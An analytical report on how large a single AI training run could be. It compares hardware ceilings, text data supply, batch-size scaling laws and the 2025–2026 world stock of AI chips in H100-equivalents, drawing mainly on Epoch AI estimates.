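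Erdil and Schneider-Joseph do not appear to have revised their limits for rack-scale hardware. *Throughput Optimization as a Strategic Lever in Large-Scale AI Systems* (2026) still cites 2 × 10^28 FLOP as the point where efficient scaling may become infeasible. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) considers frontier-scale training on many small groups of chips, which the simulation did not assess. It discusses local training methods in which copies of the model make many updates before averaging their weights, so the limits of synchronous training do not directly apply.

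### Enough text for a run of this size

A dense run at the baseline limit would need 258 trillion tokens, about 17 times as many as the largest training datasets known in 2024, which held around 15 trillion. In its projection for 2030, Epoch AI estimates that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion tokens of text after duplicates are removed. The figure could be as low as 100 trillion for collections that researchers have already compiled, or as high as 3,000 trillion with private data.

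The run would therefore need half of the indexed web, and much of that text is unsuitable. The filtering that produced FineWeb, a web dataset, removed about 85% of the original tokens. If a developer removed 80% of the indexed web, 100 trillion tokens would remain, and the run would need about 2.6 passes over them. Images and video could add the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens by Epoch AI's central estimate, but how much they would improve a language model is uncertain.

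Data is an even greater obstacle to reaching the mixture-of-experts limit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's rules imply a model with about 118 trillion parameters, of which 4.9 trillion are active for each token. Because they set the data at 20 tokens per parameter, including inactive ones, the run would need about 2,400 trillion tokens. They say researchers still need to check whether data should grow in proportion to total parameters. If it should not, the same compute would be divided differently between model size and data, and the limit would change.

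Repeating text gives the chips more to process, but the model learns less from each pass. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports much smaller runs on a pool of 1 billion tokens, with varying numbers of H100s and deadlines. Beyond a certain combination of GPUs and time, neither more GPUs nor a longer deadline lowered the loss on held-out text. A developer who runs out of new text could likewise stop benefiting from more chips before the cluster reaches the limits set by data movement.

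## How much of the world's chip stock one run could absorb

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's limit for dense runs is about 2.6 million H100s at their peak rate. By the end of 2025, companies had bought AI chips with combined peak computing power equal to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The two numbers are not directly comparable, because some of these chips were not yet running and many are much faster or slower than an H100. To account for the differences in speed, Epoch AI counts in H100-equivalents (H100e), which weight each chip by its peak arithmetic rate.

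### How Epoch AI estimates sales

Chip companies seldom publish unit sales, so Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's from the company's quarterly revenue from AI computing products. It uses remarks in earnings calls to divide that revenue among chip models, then divides each model's share by an estimated average price. For 2025, it assumed $22,000 to $30,000 for a Hopper GPU (the generation of the H100 and H200) and $33,000 to $42,000 for a GB200.

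Figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provide a good check on this method. He said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025, while Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The two errors partly cancel, so the model's total is too low by less than 1 million H100-equivalents.

The estimates for other companies rest on weaker evidence. Google buys its TPUs through the chip designer Broadcom, and Epoch AI infers from Broadcom's revenue that Google spent about $12 billion on them in 2025. To estimate the number of chips, it divides this by prices based on manufacturing costs and Broadcom's profit margin. For Amazon's Trainium2, Epoch AI first estimated sales of 2.5 million chips from the size of Amazon's data centres, then reduced this to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed the number. For Huawei, it relies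 on outside analysts, whose estimates for 2025 range from 200,000 to about 800,000 chips.

Most of the 90% intervals for individual chips and quarters span about a factor of two, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. The total should be somewhat more reliable, because errors for different chips can offset one another. Even the Trainium2 correction of 1.1 million chips is only about 0.7 million H100e, less than 4% of the stock.

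The total leaves out several smaller product lines, including Meta's and Microsoft's own chips, Intel's Gaudi, and chips from companies such as Cerebras and Groq. Epoch AI thinks these probably add less than 10%. The total also includes retired chips, but this should make little difference so far because most of the stock's computing power comes from the past two years of sales.

### Chips sold and chips running

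A chip can be sold months before it is used. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that year it said installation took weeks. The full delay can be longer, because Nvidia may record a sale when it ships a GPU to a server manufacturer, well before the finished server reaches a data centre.

Epoch AI allows for the delay between a chip's sale and its first use by counting only older sales. If chips start running one quarter after their sale, the operating stock at the end of 2025 was about 16 million H100e, the number sold by the end of September. With a delay of two quarters, it was about 12 million. So a run that needed 20 million H100e could not have started then, even if every owner had agreed to take part.

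### The stock in 2026

Older publications give lower totals, such as the 17.1 million H100e in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). According to the same report, capacity has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, the stock of 20.2 million H100e at the end of 2025 would grow to 37 million by the middle of 2026 and 67 million by the end of that year.

Newer data suggest slower growth. The stock's peak 8-bit computing power grew by a factor of 2.6 between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian summary of Epoch AI's analysis. Since companies had bought about 12 million H100e by mid-2025, this implies about 31 million by mid-2026. If chips start running one quarter after purchase, most of those would have been running by the end of September.

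Epoch AI's *Data Insights* also reports that the computing power sold per quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Extrapolating from the mid-2026 figure at that rate gives about 39 million H100e for the end of September 2026 and about 49 million for the end of the year. Broadcom's shipments for part of the third quarter are already estimated at about 800,000 TPUs, equivalent to 2 million H100s.

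The mid-2026 figure combines two rounded estimates, and the figures for later dates are extrapolations. The end of 2025 is better for detailed comparisons because Epoch AI has also estimated how much each leading developer was using then.

### Converting chips into H100-equivalents

A chip's value in H100-equivalents (H100e) is its peak rate for dense 8-bit operations divided by the H100's 1,979 TFLOP/s. A dense rate excludes any speedup from skipping zeros in the data. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives 2.53 H100e for a GB200 and puts the GB300 in the same category, which implies about 5,000 TFLOP/s for each. Google's seventh-generation TPU, the TPU7x or Ironwood, is about 2.3 H100e.

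| Chip | H100e per chip | Chips needed for 1 million H100e | H100e in 2.5 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 or GB300 | 2.53 | 395,000 | 6.3 million |
| TPU7x | 2.3 | 435,000 | 5.8 million |
| H100 | 1 | 1 million | 2.5 million |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.66 | 1.5 million | 1.6 million |
| Nvidia A100 | 0.32 | 3.2 million | 0.8 million |

The A100 value comes from a sales-data row in Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* that lists 215,200 A100s as 67,855 H100e.

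A ceiling of 2.5 million chips can therefore equal anywhere from 0.8 to 6.3 million H100e, depending on the chip. Dividing a ceiling counted in GB300s by a stock counted in H100e would understate the run's share by a factor of 2.5.

### Peak ratings and training speed

No chip trains at its peak 8-bit rate. Llama 3.1's H100s averaged 400 TFLOP/s, or 20% of their 8-bit peak, and the GB300s in NVIDIA's largest test averaged 1,060 TFLOP/s, or 21%. Llama 3.1's reported utilization is twice as high because Meta trained in 16-bit arithmetic, so it is measured against the H100's 16-bit peak, which is half the 8-bit peak.

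The ratings still work fairly well for comparing chips in these examples. The H100s sustained 400 TFLOP/s per H100e and the GB300s sustained 419, even though the models and software were different. In the MLPerf test on 8,192 chips, Google's TPUs took 11% longer than GB300s, and the TPUs' rating is about 10% lower. But the ratings underestimate NVIDIA's gain on DeepSeek-V3, where GB200s and GB300s were about three times as fast as H100s.

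Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, which depends mainly on arithmetic. Running a finished model depends more on memory and on the links between chips. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports Epoch AI's calculation that one GB300 can serve eight times as many requests from AI agents as an H200, although the GB300's 8-bit rating is only about 2.5 times as high. The calculation assumes that each request has 262,000 tokens already in memory and about 1,000 new ones. In a test with the model Kimi K3, GB300s achieved about half the calculated throughput.

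Training speed also depends more on the links between chips as a run approaches its chip ceiling. If the gradient exchange is the bottleneck, replacing H100s with B200s in ordinary eight-GPU servers adds H100-equivalents without making the run faster. The ratings are therefore least reliable for very large runs, where they matter most here.

### What the leading developers use

No developer has access to more than a small part of the stock. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

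| Developer | Median, H100e | 90% interval, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e, or 31% of the chips sold by then and 38% to 51% of those running. Recommendation systems, smaller developers and ordinary cloud customers used much of the rest.

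The OpenAI estimate starts from the company's figure of 1.9 gigawatts for its data centres. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's mix of GPUs matches the mix Nvidia sold. It allows 1,453 watts for each Hopper and 2,090 for each Blackwell, including supporting equipment, which gives about 945 H100e per megawatt. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing gives 1.64 million H100e, close to the 1.74 million estimated from power.

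Only part of this fleet can work on one training run. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its computing power to serve its models and half for research and development. In 2024, most of its research and development computing went to experiments instead of final training runs. If the same was true in 2025, OpenAI's final runs that year together averaged less than a quarter of the fleet, or less than about 440,000 H100e.

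OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. Another fourfold increase, which Epoch AI considered likely in May 2026, would bring OpenAI's fleet to about 7 million H100e by the end of 2026. That is more than all five developers used a year earlier.

### The largest site

SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis is the largest single site by computing capacity. It had about 1.11 million H100e at the start of November 2026, according to *Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска уже опередил Stargate*, which cites Epoch AI. Epoch AI's own list projects 1.1 million for July 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* still called Colossus 2 the world's largest AI data centre in November.

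At 2.53 H100e per GPU, 1.11 million H100e is about 440,000 GPUs. Hardwareluxx reports 550,000 GPUs, which would be 1.39 million H100e. That matches the size Epoch AI expects after an expansion, so Hardwareluxx's number probably describes the finished site.

A ranking by power gives a different order. The next table uses the power figures from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), which cover computing equipment but not cooling:

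| Site | Power, November 2026 | Computing capacity | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 820,000 H100e, projected for June 2026 | 790 |
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 1.11 million H100e | 1,170 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 1.0 million H100e, projected for November 2026 | 1,210 |

New Carlisle has the most power but the least computing capacity because its Trainium2 chips provide about 750 H100e per megawatt, compared with about 1,210 for GB200s. All these values are estimates. For the largest sites, Epoch AI expects its capacity estimate to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value 80% of the time.

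SpaceXAI, the software company Cursor and Anthropic all use Colossus 2, so a run on the whole site would have to displace other work.

### Three ceilings compared with the stock

The ceilings from the earlier calculations differ by a factor of about 100. A layout similar to Llama's gives a ceiling of 25,000 GB300s. Raising it to 300,000 requires either much wider matrices or much smaller passes than developers use today. The simulation gives a ceiling of about 2.5 million H100s for a dense model, and the arithmetic upper bound for GB300s happens to be similar.

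The next table converts each ceiling into H100-equivalents and divides it by four totals. The first three totals are for December 2025, and the fourth, the site figure, is for November 2026.

| Ceiling | In H100e | World stock sold (20 million) | Five developers (6.1 million) | OpenAI (1.74 million) | Colossus 2 (1.11 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 GB300s | 63,000 | 0.3% | 1% | 4% | 6% |
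| 300,000 GB300s | 760,000 | 4% | 12% | 44% | 68% |
| 2.5 million H100s | 2.5 million | 13% | 41% | 143% | 225% |
| 2.5 million GB300s | 6.3 million | 32% | 103% | 363% | 570% |

With a layout like Llama's, one run can use only a few of every thousand chips sold, so a developer would reach the limit on useful chips long before the world ran out of them. Even one site can supply enough chips for nearly 18 such runs.

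A run at the middle ceiling would use most of the chips in Colossus 2, or nearly half of OpenAI's 2025 fleet. At the highest ceilings, the batch could supply work for more chips than either has. Epoch AI projects that the first single sites with more than 2.5 million H100e will be QTS Cedar Rapids, with 3.5 million in late 2027, and Meta Hyperion, with 3.7 million in early 2028.

A run's share of the world stock is higher if only operating chips are counted. A run on 2.5 million H100s would have needed 16% to 21% of the operating stock at the end of 2025, but only 8% of the 31 million H100e sold by mid-2026. The maximum number of physical chips a run can use becomes a smaller share of the stock each year unless faster chips or larger batches raise that maximum.

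There may also not be enough chips of one kind. By Nvidia's count, 2.5 million H100s would be more than 60% of all the Hoppers it had shipped outside China by October 2025. The same number of Blackwells would be over 80% of that generation's shipments, many of which were the older B200 version.

A developer doesn't have to use as many chips as the ceiling allows. Finishing the assumed 50-trillion-token run in 90 days would take 20,600 GB300s, which are equivalent to 52,000 H100e, or 0.26% of the world's stock at the end of 2025.

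### A run on all 20 million H100-equivalents

The calculation can also start from the stock and ask what kind of run would fill it. If each H100e sustains 40% of an H100's 16-bit peak of 990 TFLOP/s, the compute available in 90 days is

20 million × 0.4 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 7.78 million seconds ≈ 6.2 × 10^28 FLOP

Applying 40% to the 8-bit peak would double the result, but it would assume about twice the speed that Llama's H100s or NVIDIA's GB300s sustained.

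At 20 tokens per parameter, compute is 120 times the square of the number of parameters, so the run would train a dense model with about 22.7 trillion parameters on 453 trillion tokens. This is about 90% of the 500 trillion tokens that Epoch AI estimates for the indexed web before filtering for quality. A run on the 31 million H100e of mid-2026 would need about 564 trillion tokens, more than the whole indexed web.

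Renting 20 million H100s for 90 days at the 2024 price of $3.50 per hour would cost about $150 billion, three times what OpenAI planned to spend on computing in 2026. At 945 H100 equivalents per megawatt, the equipment would draw about 21 gigawatts.

The batch this run needs depends on how finely the work can be divided. One estimate starts from the simulation's limit of 2 × 10^28 FLOP, reached with a batch of 27 million tokens and about 590 blocks. The limit grows with the square of batch tokens per block, so 3.1 times the compute requires 1.75 times as many tokens per block. Under the simulation's rule for depth, the larger model has about 690 blocks. Together, these increases raise the batch to about 55 million tokens.

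A stricter estimate comes from the short formula for the number of chips. It requires every one of 20 million H100s, in 2.5 million servers, to receive pieces of work large enough to run at its peak rate:

B / L = N × 4 × d′² × b′ / P ≈ 182,000 tokens per block

For 690 blocks, that is a batch of about 125 million tokens. The stricter estimate is probably too high for chips that run at 40% of their peak, because slower arithmetic leaves more time for moving data. The lower estimate relies on the simulation's simplifications, such as ignoring failures. Either batch would allow one or two seconds per update, far more than the latency minimum of about 25 milliseconds.

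### Batch-size laws that would fill the stock

The next table applies the batch-size laws to 453 trillion training tokens and compares the results with both estimates:

| Batch-size assumption | Useful batch, tokens | If the run needs 55 million | If it needs 125 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth stops at the OLMo level | 16.8 million | Too small | Too small |
| Sixth root of compute | 32 million | Too small | Too small |
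| Cerebras law, 20% extra data | 114 million | Large enough | Slightly too small |
| Zhang's law, 20% extra data | 137 million | Large enough | Large enough |
| Cerebras law, 100% extra data | 570 million | Large enough | Large enough |
| DeepSeek's law | 760 million | Large enough | Large enough |

If the 453 trillion tokens already include the 20% of extra data, the values fall by about 8%, to 126 million under Zhang's law and 105 million under the stricter version of the Cerebras law. The value under Zhang's law is then only just above 125 million.

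On these assumptions, a single dense run could occupy the whole stock under both laws fitted to the critical batch size, although the Cerebras law may require slightly more than 20% extra data. But this extrapolates far beyond the experiments. The run would use about 18,000 times as much data as the largest run in Zhang's data experiment and about 3,200 times as much as the Cerebras runs that compared many batch sizes. The DeepSeek result is weaker evidence because that law describes the optimal rather than the critical batch size.

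Under the sixth-root rule, one run could usefully employ at most 2.6 million H100s at peak speed, or 5.1 million at half of peak. That is 13% to 26% of the world's stock of 20 million H100 equivalents. If batch size stops growing at the level measured on OLMo, the share falls to between 6% and 13%.

A shallower model could change the answer for the sixth-root rule. The curve fitted to DeepMind's models gives about 350 blocks instead of 690, which halves the required batch to between 28 and 64 million tokens. A batch of 32 million tokens would then be large enough by the lower estimate.

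A mixture-of-experts model might also fit, since Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's limit for such models on H100s is 7 × 10^28 FLOP, slightly above the 6.2 × 10^28 FLOP the whole-stock run would use. But that limit depends on the unproven assumption that more experts allow larger batches, and the run would need several times as much text as the indexed web contains.

Newer hardware reduces the required batch if the gains from 72-GPU racks hold up in practice. If the whole stock consisted of GB200 racks (about 7.9 million GPUs), the short formula gives a required batch of about 12 million tokens for 16-bit training at peak rates, low enough that even the OLMo level would suffice. With 8-bit arithmetic but 16-bit storage and communication, the requirement returns to about 50 million tokens.

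### Mixed chips, separate owners and scattered sites

All these estimates treat the stock as one uniform cluster, but synchronous training on mixed chips runs at the pace of the slowest ones unless the developer gives faster chips more work.

Suppose a run used all 4 million Hoppers and 3 million Blackwells that Nvidia had shipped outside China by October 2025. If each Hopper counts as one H100e and each Blackwell as 2.53, the total is 11.6 million H100e. But if every GPU received the same amount of work, the Blackwells would wait for the Hoppers, and the run would go no faster than on 7 million H100s. The run would be faster on the Blackwells alone, which are equivalent to 7.6 million H100s.

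Dividing the batch in proportion to speed would avoid the waiting but require a larger batch. If each Hopper already has the smallest efficient amount of work, each Blackwell needs about 2.5 times that amount to stay equally busy. Adding TPUs and Trainium chips would also require software that can split one model across different processors and combine their gradients.

The stock is also divided among competing companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of it in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Google, the largest owner, held about a quarter, or 5 million H100 equivalents, and used about half of its capacity for its cloud business. A run on more than a quarter of the stock would therefore need chips from several competitors, which also use them to serve customers.

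Some of the chips are in countries that are unlikely to share a run. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Excluding China alone would reduce the 20 million H100e to about 18 million.

Colossus 2 has less than 6% of the computing power sold by the end of 2025, so a run using the whole stock would need 18 sites of that size. Epoch AI says developers have connected several campuses for training, but only for runs smaller than the largest ones. At the end of March 2026, the data centres in its dataset had 5.2 million H100 equivalents in operation, about a quarter of what companies had bought by the end of 2025. The rest was in smaller or untracked sites.
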